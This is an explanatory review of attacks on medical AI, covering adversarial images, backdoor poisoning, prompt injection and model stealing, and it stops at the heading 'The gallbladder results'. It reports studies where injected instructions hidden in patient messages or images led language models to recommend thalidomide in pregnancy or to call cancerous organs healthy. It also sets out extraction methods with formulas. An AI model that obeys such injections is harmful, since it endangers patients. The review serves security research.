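# Model stealing and adversarial fine-tuning as attacks on medical AI, and how they differ from input-level attacks

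## What an attacker can reach in a medical AI system

Medical AI systems take in patient data and return something a clinician can use, such as a label on an X-ray, a draft report or an answer about a drug. Most use machine learning, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, instead of writing the rules by hand. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend such models.

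Researchers studying attacks on medical AI have worked mostly on input-level attacks, which alter the model's input but leave the model unchanged. An attacker might add faint noise to a scan so that a classifier misses a tumour, or hide an instruction in a document that a language model reads. Two less studied kinds of attack target the model itself. In model stealing, or model extraction, an attacker queries the model under attack (the victim model) and trains a copy (the surrogate model) on the answers. In tampering, an attacker changes the victim model by adding or altering training data (data poisoning), training an existing model further on harmful examples (adversarial fine-tuning), or changing selected parameters directly (weight editing). Any of these tampering methods can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern (the trigger).

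Each kind of attack requires access to a medical AI system at a different point, as the history of a single chest X-ray model shows.

### One X-ray model, from data to hospital

Jianming Liang's group at Arizona State University built Ark+, a foundation model for chest X-rays. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own tasks. Liang explained in ASU News' *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025) that the group trained Ark+ on many datasets by supervised learning, in which the model learns to match the label supplied with each image.

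The images come from hospitals around the world, and many of the collections are public. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* lists several that were used to build ARK6, an earlier model in the series: MIMIC, ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health, CheXpert, VinDr and the data from a pneumonia-detection contest. Anyone can download ChestX-ray14, according to the data statement in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), while CheXpert requires registration and the MIMIC and VinDr X-rays require credentials. These access rules do little to prevent someone from changing an image or a label before publication.

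Many hospital staff could alter the data a medical AI system learns from, because they enter data as part of their jobs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, name radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping staff, data analysts and research coordinators. The insiders in their analysis can change only the data they already handle at work, and cannot see the model's code or access the training machines. The paper's attack scenarios are thought experiments based on published security research, not documented incidents. A false label might not stand out. Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, pointed out that trainees or software often do the labelling, and that even expert clinicians disagree about some images.

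Pretraining is the long first round of training that gives a foundation model its general ability. Liang's group ran it on Anvil, a shared supercomputer at Purdue University. The model's security therefore depends on Anvil's operators, who have no part in patient care, and on the developers of the software libraries used by the training code. Anyone who controls the code or the machine during pretraining can alter the model's weights without poisoning any images.

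How developers distribute a model determines much of what an attacker can do. Liang's group released Ark+ openly, and in the journal paper *Ark+* (2026) they hoped that others would share code and datasets too. Anyone who downloads the weights has white-box access, meaning they can inspect and change the model's parameters as well as see its outputs, so they don't need to steal the model by querying it. Other developers keep the weights to themselves. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examines a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, which outsiders can use only through a programming interface. They send an image and get back a list of numbers that summarises it. Model stealing makes sense when an attacker has only this kind of access, known as black-box access.

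Open release has its own weak point, because a hospital has to find the model file and trust it. Vrettos, Papadaki and colleagues (2026) catalogued 1,694 radiology models with open code or weights in *OpenRad*, 233 of them for chest X-rays, and found them scattered over personal GitHub pages, institutional websites and journal supplements. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* that an attacker who plants a tampered weight file in a repository could put a backdoor into clinical AI without touching a hospital's own systems.

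The next people to handle the model are those who adapt it. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested how well Ark+ and seven other pretrained models could be adapted to detect collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts. The heart images were 5,000 private X-rays from the researchers' own institution. Whoever selects and labels such a local set can influence the result, and a few thousand images are far easier to tamper with than the hundreds of thousands used to train a foundation model. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), a risk analysis of language models in healthcare, lists access to the training data or pipeline, scheduled retraining, and a lack of filtering as openings for a poisoner.

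A fine-tuned model is not yet a clinical product. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026), which describes another chest X-ray model, states that clinical use would require validation on outside and future patients, regulatory review and monitoring. Once a hospital installs a model, clinicians send it images and read the results. If an outside company hosts the model, that company may hold the weights and see every query.

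### The standard vocabulary

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the common terms. It classifies attacks by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Attackers' goals follow an old division in computer security between confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker breaks confidentiality by finding out whose scans were in the training data or by copying a private model. Integrity means that the system does what its designers intended, so a planted misdiagnosis violates it. Availability means that the service works when people need it. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) lists the corresponding harms in a hospital as interference with medical procedures, leaks of health records, and disrupted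 access. For generative models, which produce text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's limits on outputs.

NIST classifies model extraction as a violation of privacy, its term for what traditional security calls confidentiality. Its definition of extraction covers attempts to learn a model's architecture or parameters through queries. An attacker may settle for a surrogate that gives the same answers, whatever its inner workings. Evasion, the NIST term for altering the inputs of a finished model, violates integrity. Poisoning can also violate integrity, or availability if the attacker just wants the model to perform badly. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) similarly divides the threats to medical AI into poisoning, evasion and model extraction.

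Vassilev and colleagues define "white-box" and "black-box" attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a grey-box attacker is anywhere in between. But an attacker can have full access to a model without full knowledge of the system. If a hospital published a model's weights but kept the patient images private, an attacker would have white-box access to the model while knowing little about its data.

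"Adversarial fine-tuning" has two nearly opposite meanings. It can mean an attack, in which someone trains a model on harmful examples until it misbehaves. Some researchers instead use it for a defence, a form of adversarial training in which developers fine-tune a model on adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly so that a model misreads them) to make it harder to fool. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for one version of the attack, in which the attacker trains a model further to remove its refusals or other safety measures. They also list fine-tuning among the ways to repair a model that contains a backdoor.

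### Five questions for any attack

A threat model describes the attacker that a system must withstand. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to compare experiments.

1. Who attacks?
2. What access does the attacker have? It may be a query budget (the number of inputs the attacker may send), a share of the training data, or the weights.
3. What does the attacker know about the model's design and training data? An attacker without the private data may need proxy data, meaning other data to use for queries in its place.
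4. What is the attack for?
5. How do the experimenters measure success?

Measures of attack success are easy to confuse. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, and each study defines it differently. Model-stealing papers often report agreement, the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and victim models give the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

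*SoK*, a survey of security and privacy risks in healthcare AI by Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), includes an experiment in which a cybercriminal can alter some of a model's training data and later inputs, perhaps through a virus in the hospital's data storage, but does not know the model's architecture or weights. The attacker wants a heart-rhythm classifier to report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, whenever a short artificial wave appears in the recording, and otherwise to seem normal. When the wave covered 2% of the recording and the attacker poisoned 5% of the training data, the trigger worked 97.67% of the time, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 85.08% to 83.05%. A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen just that two-point drop. With 1% of the data poisoned, the same trigger never worked, so the result depends heavily on how much of the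 training set the attacker can alter.

An attacker who wants to ruin a model altogether may need far more control over its data. In a test on intensive-care records, Chang and colleagues randomly flipped labels for models that predict whether a patient will survive. With a tenth of the labels flipped, a decision tree lost about nine percentage points of accuracy and five other models hardly changed. Most of the models collapsed only when half the labels were wrong, and the researchers consider that much control impractical outside the laboratory.

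### Who would attack, and why

The same survey describes five likely attackers.

| Attacker | Usual access | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Normally none to the model, but may supply data, for instance through telemedicine | To hide a stigmatised condition, or to move up a surgery waiting list |
| Healthcare practitioner | Black-box queries and control over the inputs | To bill for unnecessary treatment or commit insurance fraud |
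| Machine-learning service provider | Anything from training data to the model itself | To learn private information while running the service as promised |
| Insurer or other outside organisation | Little of its own, so it would probably work with another attacker | To profit from altered predictions |
| Cybercriminal | No direct control; enters through outdated hospital software or deceptive emails | To extort money, steal patient data or disrupt services |

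Chang and colleagues cite a US fraud case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case shows why a clinician might want a false diagnosis on file, but not that anyone has attacked an AI model to get one. Abtahi and colleagues describe other motives for insiders, who may want to sabotage their institution, harm a particular group of patients or undermine a rival health system.

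The five do not include a competitor who wants a cheap copy of a commercial model, and the survey's main table has no column for model stealing, the attack such a competitor would use. The table sorts published attacks into evasion, poisoning, backdoors and availability attacks, with three further columns for confidentiality: membership inference (finding out whether a patient's record was in the training data), model inversion (working back from a model to sensitive features of that data) and data reconstruction (recovering the records themselves). The text mentions "model privacy attacks" once, but the paper it cites there is about inferring patients' genetic traits from a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which the table counts as model inversion. The missing column suggests that people surveying the field had paid little attention to model stealing, though it does not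 prove that nobody had tried to copy a medical model.

Chang and colleagues collected 101 security and AI papers from the previous ten years, and they report that 43.8% of the surveyed studies dealt with evasion and 8.2% with availability. Diagnosis from images accounted for 41.1%. These figures are rough, but they clearly tilt towards attacks that alter inputs. Only 28 of the papers came from searches of named conferences. The other 73 came from Google Scholar and a preprint server, and the team read only the first ten pages of about 19,000 Google Scholar results. The percentages also don't fit a total of 101 (44 papers would be 43.6%), so they must be calculated from a different total, perhaps the attack papers alone.

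Much less is known about attacks outside the laboratory. Rahi and colleagues studied 44 hacking groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted healthcare between 2017 and 2024, including Chinese state-sponsored groups and ransomware gangs. The recorded attacks were break-ins to ordinary computer systems, and 12 of the 44 used valid accounts to get in or move around. They argue that the same methods would reach clinical AI, but they infer this by matching lists of techniques, and they acknowledge that existing threat models for clinical AI rest mainly on laboratory demonstrations.

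Poisoning has happened in other fields. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material the public submitted. Outsiders cannot poison a hospital model this way if its weights stay fixed between updates. An attacker would have to access either its data before the next round of training or the weight file itself.

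## Changing an input to get a wrong diagnosis

Input-level attacks begin once a finished model is in use. Most of the theory comes from research on image classifiers, where the attack is an optimisation problem.

### Computing an adversarial example

Suppose a classifier with parameters θ receives an image x, stored as n pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a target class t, such as "no disease", and looks for an altered image x′ that the classifier will put in that class. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, states the problem this way:

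$$\min_{x'} L(\theta, x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

L is the loss, which developers reduce during training. It is small when the classifier gives class t a high probability, so the attacker chooses a wrong diagnosis as t and minimises the loss. The first constraint limits the change in any pixel to ε, and a small enough ε makes the change invisible. The second keeps every pixel value in the valid range. An attacker who would accept any wrong diagnosis can instead maximise the loss for the correct label y.

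Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick way to find such an image, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in the useful direction:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$$

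If any wrong answer will do, the minus becomes a plus and y replaces t. The method needs only one gradient calculation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method doesn't look for the smallest change that would work.

For example, a linear classifier for a four-pixel image multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports disease if the total is above zero. If the weights are 2, −1, 1 and −3, and the pixels are 0.50, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.40, the score is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier reports disease. To get "no disease", the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.05 gives 0.45, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.45. The score is then 0.90 − 0.25 + 0.65 − 1.35 = −0.05, so the classifier reports no disease.

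That patient was a borderline case. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the method also works on confident predictions because real images have so many pixels. If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the score moves by about 10. In a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, that is enough to take the probability of disease from 99.3% to 0.7%. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04.

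Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the method to work. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, gave a photograph. Their ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### Three medical classifiers and an argument about billing

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) tested such attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained classifiers on public data to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Their main attack, projected gradient descent, repeated the gradient-sign step 20 times while keeping every pixel within ε = 0.02 of its original value. They also tested adversarial patches, visible patterns that an attacker optimises once and can then place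 on any image. In the black-box versions, they computed the attack on a separately trained model with the same architecture and then used it against the target model.

| Input | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible noise, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
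| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control. Covering part of the picture did some damage, but far less than an optimised pattern did.

The attacker in the black-box rows is well equipped. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) noted in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that earlier medical studies, including this one, had trained the attacker's model and the victim model on the same data. In their own experiments, the attack was considerably weaker when the two models had different training data, and weaker still when their architectures also differed.

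The experiment became well known through a policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019). The article discusses who would gain from such an attack, mainly using the example of US medical billing. Insurers pay doctors according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some doctors "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. The article puts medical fraud at $250 billion. In response, insurers use automated fraud detectors, and by 2019 some had begun to ask for images or text as proof.

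Suppose an insurer will pay for removing a mole only if its own classifier classifies the mole as malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. If the insurer starts checking that each picture belongs to the right patient, the dermatologist could instead add invisible adversarial noise to a photograph of the patient's own mole. According to the 2018 paper, retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the check would probably catch a swapped photograph, but adversarial noise leaves the identifying features in place. The dermatologist could also choose borderline moles, on which human reviewers would disagree anyway.

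An insurer could also add noise to mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company could add it to scans taken after treatment to make a trial succeed. Finlayson and colleagues describe a legal practice that follows similar logic. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome instead of the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to reject claims that combined the syndrome with obesity.

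All this is evidence of motive, but the *Science* article says nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether such attacks were the biggest concern in medical machine learning.

### What later image studies found

Ordinary training still leaves medical classifiers open to these attacks. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), standard classifiers fell to 0% balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) under attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255. Adversarially trained models did much better, scoring between 57% and 74% under attack on five datasets, compared with 73% to 84% on clean images.

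Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that after ordinary medical fine-tuning, their accuracy dropped to about 25% under projected gradient descent. Here too, adversarial training preserved much more of the accuracy. The attacker doesn't need the victim model's weights either. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack that is computed on openly available models and shifts the victim model's attention from the diseased area towards the background.

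Other studies test attacks that change what the image shows. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested a diagnostic model and human readers on fake medical images made by a generative network. According to the trade news site DOTmed, 69.1% of the fakes fooled the model, and five radiologists' accuracy on the images ranged from 29% to 71%. A careful human reader is therefore a weak safeguard against such fakes.

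### Prompt injection in medical advice

An attacker targeting a language model can write an instruction into the input instead of computing gradients. The model receives instructions and data together, so it may follow a command that came from neither the patient nor the clinician.

Lee, Jun and colleagues tested this in simulated conversations between patients and commercial models (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025). In each of 12 scenarios, the attack was meant to make the model recommend an unsuitable or dangerous product, ranging from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Each conversation had six turns, and at the third a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message. In the seven less harmful scenarios, the instructions used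 the patient's details to make the product seem reasonable. In the five that the researchers rated most harmful, the instructions contained invented research or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model made an unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

The main experiment used three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each scenario ran three times per model with the injection and three times without, giving 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), while 4 of the controls contained an unsafe recommendation. It succeeded every time against the OpenAI and Google models and in 30 of 36 conversations with Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three attempts involving thalidomide. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation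 remained in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations.

The 94.4% figure comes from repeated runs of 12 scenarios, so it is not an estimate for medical questions in general. The paper also seems to have swapped two of its results. It gives 33 successes in 36 trials for extremely high harm and 42 in 45 for high harm, but its list of scenarios implies 45 trials in the first group and 36 in the second. A swap would hardly matter, since the two rates are close, at 91.7% and 93.3%.

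Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, using code that imitated a compromised web browser and altered the patient's first message. The attack worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and never in the controls. Fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to rank the models, but they show that a refined attack could get past the safeguards of leading models in October 2025. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also covers attacks through prompts.

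### Prompt injection in medical images

An attacker can also put an instruction inside an image. For *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) collected 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. They asked four models to describe the images and injected an instruction to call the organ healthy. They placed the instruction in the text prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it, and sometimes made the writing tiny or nearly the same colour as the background.

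The study reports 594 attacks, but the trial counts with its main results add up to 509. It defines attack success as the rate of missed cancers with the injection minus the rate without it.

| Model | Attacked trials | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 162 | 17% | 57% | 40% |
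| GPT-4o | 162 | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 104 | 41% | 92% | 51% |

Subtracting the baseline separates the attack's effect from the model's ordinary mistakes, but it can make a poor model look more resistant to attack. Reka Core missed more cancers under attack than GPT-4o did, but its attack success rate is lower because it already missed so many without the attack. These percentages are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' 94.4%, which has no baseline subtracted.

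Nearly invisible writing worked about as well as plain writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. As a defence, Clusmann and colleagues added a sentence reminding the model to behave ethically, which cut successful injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not significantly help the other three models. Using a second model as a supervisor didn't solve the problem. Because every image showed cancer, the study could measure only missed disease, not false alarms.

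*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the body. Injecting text into the prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four, from 0.80 to 0.45. False writing that stayed on screen throughout the clip lowered it to 0.50, and writing that appeared only briefly did less harm. In clips without bleeding, a false message that there was bleeding lowered Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.03.

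### What the attacker needs

Each of these attacks requires access to the particular input. An attacker using Finlayson and colleagues' invisible noise must add it to the image file before the model processes it. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gain access through scans that arrive on disc from an outside imaging centre, a malicious browser extension, or the connection to an outside company that runs the model. In surgery, Zhang and colleagues point to the link between the endoscope and the model.

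Some input-level attacks can affect more than one patient. A dishonest ophthalmologist could attach an adversarial patch to a camera lens and affect every picture the camera takes, and a browser extension could alter every question that one user types. But the effect stops when someone removes the patch or the extension, because the model hasn't changed.

The attacker also needs to choose a specific wrong output. An instruction to report a healthy organ does not cause a wrong diagnosis if the organ is healthy. The attacker can avoid choosing a target by maximising the loss for the correct label, but then has to know the correct label, and a yes-or-no diagnosis has only one wrong answer anyway.

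### Why not alter the report instead?

Someone who can alter a scan on a hospital's computers could often alter the report as well, which takes no machine learning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a broader version of this objection. It looked for real situations in which an attacker would need a change that people cannot distinguish from the original, and found none. In one of its examples, a model defended against such changes was less accurate in everyday use, and was worth that loss only if attacks of exactly this kind occurred at least 7.1% of the time.

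An intruder with access to scans can also forge them. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes software that adds or removes signs of disease in three-dimensional scans, and *Jekyll* (2021) describes a method that gives a patient's X-ray the signs of a chosen disease while preserving the patient's anatomy. Both are meant to deceive the doctor as well as the model. Bortsova and colleagues argue that such forgeries are hard to make convincing and may need large training sets, whereas an image with faint noise is sure to look realistic.

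That advantage matters only in some settings. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can still see the tumour despite the invisible noise, and if nobody ever looks at the scan, the attacker doesn't need to hide the noise. The attack makes most sense when a machine makes the diagnosis and a person may check the image afterwards.

Insurance claims fit that description and provide the best reply to the objection. The dermatologist controls the photograph, but the insurer runs the classifier and makes the decision, so there is no report for the dermatologist to alter. Finlayson made this point in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), saying the risk arises when the person submitting data and the owner of the system want different things. Bortsova and colleagues add that altered images might be harder to detect than altered diagnostic codes. They also cite an investigation that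 found more than 45 million medical images exposed on unprotected servers, though being able to view an image doesn't necessarily let an attacker change it before a model reads it.

If the threat is real, hospitals could record a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, as Finlayson and colleagues proposed in *Science*. The fingerprint would reveal any later change to the file, but not a patch on the lens. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, warned that the article's recommendations might do more harm than good. Slee saw a close resemblance between adversarial examples and the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes.

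The objection also applies to some prompt injections. Lee and colleagues' test on the larger models assumes that code in a patient's browser can rewrite the question, but such code could probably rewrite the answer on the screen too, so the attacker may not need to manipulate the language model at all. The objection is weaker for an instruction hidden in a scan from an outside imaging centre, because whoever made the scan may have no other access to the hospital's systems.

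## Copying an ultrasound classifier with 5,000 queries

An attacker can steal a model as an ordinary paying customer, without altering any patient's scan. Two earlier studies, neither mainly about medicine, developed the basic techniques.

### Solving for a model's parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML, companies that train models for customers and answer queries online. The easiest target was a logistic regression. Given an input x with d features, it returns the probability

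$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The attacker doesn't know the d weights in w or the constant β, but can rearrange the formula into log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + β, a linear equation in those d + 1 unknowns. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries with random inputs are almost always enough to work out the whole model.

Suppose a model has two features. It returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), which gives β = −1. It returns 0.731 for (1, 0), so the first weight is 2, and 0.047 for (0, 1), so the second is −2. These three queries give the attacker all the model's parameters, apart from rounding error.

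Tramèr and colleagues copied two logistic regressions on Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013. Each copy gave the same answer as the original on every test input. The researchers had trained the original models in their own accounts. These attacks need the service to return precise probabilities. Other attacks, which need only a label, matched several types of model on more than 99% of possible inputs but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

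### Training a network to imitate the answers

A deep image classifier has millions of parameters, and an attacker cannot simply solve for them. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested Tramèr and colleagues' approach and report that it did no better than chance. They instead trained a new network to give the same answers as the victim, without recovering the victim's parameters. Their attacker does not know the victim's design, its training data or even what its output classes mean.

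One of their four victim models, trained on about 34,000 retinal photographs, graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. The attacker sent it 60,000 everyday photographs from public collections, recorded the five probabilities it returned for each one, and trained the surrogate to reproduce them. The probabilities had no medical meaning for these photographs, but they still carried information about how the victim processes images.

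On 1,000 retinal test images, the victim's accuracy was 58.1%, and the surrogates' was 47.7% or 47.0%, depending on which photo collection supplied the queries. The test set had 200 images of each grade, so guessing would score 20%. The better surrogate had 82% of the victim's accuracy, but only 73% of its advantage over guessing. When the attacker used the victim's own training images as queries, the surrogate reached 54.3%. A more elaborate method, which used the victim's answers to learn which photographs to send next, did not help. The retinal classifier was confident about every image, so its answers were of little use for choosing the next ones.

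The researchers also copied a commercial face-analysis service with queries that cost $30, and the surrogates reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which re-examined the *Knockoff Nets* attack, points out that the attack assumes the service returns a complete list of probabilities for every query. Orekondy and colleagues tested a service that returned only the top label, using a classifier of 256 everyday objects. The surrogate reached 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with full probabilities. Researchers still use the attack as a benchmark, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

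### Accuracy and agreement

Tramèr and colleagues wanted a copy that gave the same answers as the original, while Orekondy and colleagues wanted one that did the same job well. For N test images x with correct labels y, a victim V and a surrogate S, the two measures are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[S(x_i) = V(x_i)]$$

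𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the victim is right 90% of the time, a surrogate that agrees with it on every image is also right 90% of the time, while a surrogate that is always right agrees with it on only 90% of images.

A competitor who wants a cheap product needs an accurate surrogate, while someone preparing further attacks on the victim needs one that matches the victim's outputs, including its mistakes. These aims can lead to quite different surrogates. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, surrogates made for computing adversarial examples only approximate the victim's decision boundaries (the borders between its classes) and classify much less accurately than surrogates made to do the victim's job.

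How often the surrogate agrees with the victim also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement both on realistic test data and on inputs drawn evenly from everything the model would accept. A surrogate may match the victim on scans from ordinary patients but differ from it on other inputs.

### How QueryWise works

*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2024) considers a more restrictive medical service. The attacker sees only the top label, knows nothing about the victim model's training data or settings, and can send 5,000 images. The paper introduces QueryWise, an attack designed for these conditions.

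Raj and colleagues mainly attacked RadFormer, which classifies ultrasound images of the gallbladder as normal, benign (abnormal but not cancerous) or malignant. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (*RadFormer*, 2022) trained it on images from one hospital in northern India and released it publicly, so it could serve as a stand-in for a commercial model. For proxy data, Raj and colleagues used 15,800 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos and ignored the diagnoses that came with them.

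In the first stage, the attacker sends 5,000 of the frames to the victim and trains a network, the anchor model, on the labels it returns. The attacker can choose the frames at random, as in *Knockoff Nets*, or with k-Center, which picks a varied set over several rounds. An ordinary attack would stop here and use the anchor model as the surrogate.

QueryWise adds a second stage to make use of the 10,800 frames that the victim never saw. The attacker trains another network, the student, on all the frames, with the anchor and a third network, the teacher, supplying the missing answers. The student becomes the surrogate. Its training minimises a total loss:

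$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_l + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_u$$

The first part covers labelled frames and the second covers unlabelled ones. Raj and colleagues set λ to 1, which weights the two parts equally. The labelled loss is itself a mixture:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}$$

The cross-entropy term, L_CE, is large when the student gives a low probability to the label the victim chose. The distillation term, L_KD, is large when the student's probabilities differ from the anchor's. With α = 0.4, the victim's labels count for somewhat more than the anchor's opinion. For a single image, the distillation term is

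$$\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_s}{\tau}\right),\ \sigma\!\left(\frac{q_a}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Here q_s and q_a are the raw scores that the student and the anchor give each class, and σ turns scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. Dividing the scores by the temperature τ = 1.5 makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose the anchor gives a frame scores of 4.5 for malignant, 1 for benign and 0 for normal. The probabilities are 96.0%, 2.9% and 1.1%, and the temperature softens them to 87.2%, 8.5% and 4.3%. The student can learn from these that the frame looks more like a benign case than a normal one, which it could not learn from the label "malignant" alone.

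For unlabelled frames there is no answer from the victim, so the student imitates the other two networks:

$$\mathcal{L}_u = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}^{t} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}^{a}$$

The first term compares the student with the teacher, and the second compares it with the anchor. Raj and colleagues gave them equal weight (β = 0.5). The anchor's less confident predictions would add too many errors, so this loss includes only frames for which the anchor gives some class a probability above 95%, a threshold the example frame just passes.

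The teacher starts as a copy of the anchor and changes slowly. After each small batch of training images, the attacker updates its weights θ_t using the student's weights θ_s:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_t + 0.001\,\theta_s$$

At that rate, the teacher's original weighting halves after about 700 batches. The teacher therefore incorporates what the student learns without following every fluctuation in the student's training, while the anchor stays fixed.

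The victim's labels can be very uneven across the three classes, so QueryWise also adjusts the student's scores to stop it from neglecting the rare ones. In their reply to reviewers, Raj and colleagues reported unpublished tests of which parts matter. Removing the anchor lowered accuracy significantly, removing the teacher had a smaller effect, and the adjustment for rare classes gave mixed results. Those tests used small everyday photographs, so the results may not hold for ultrasound.

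### The gallbladder results

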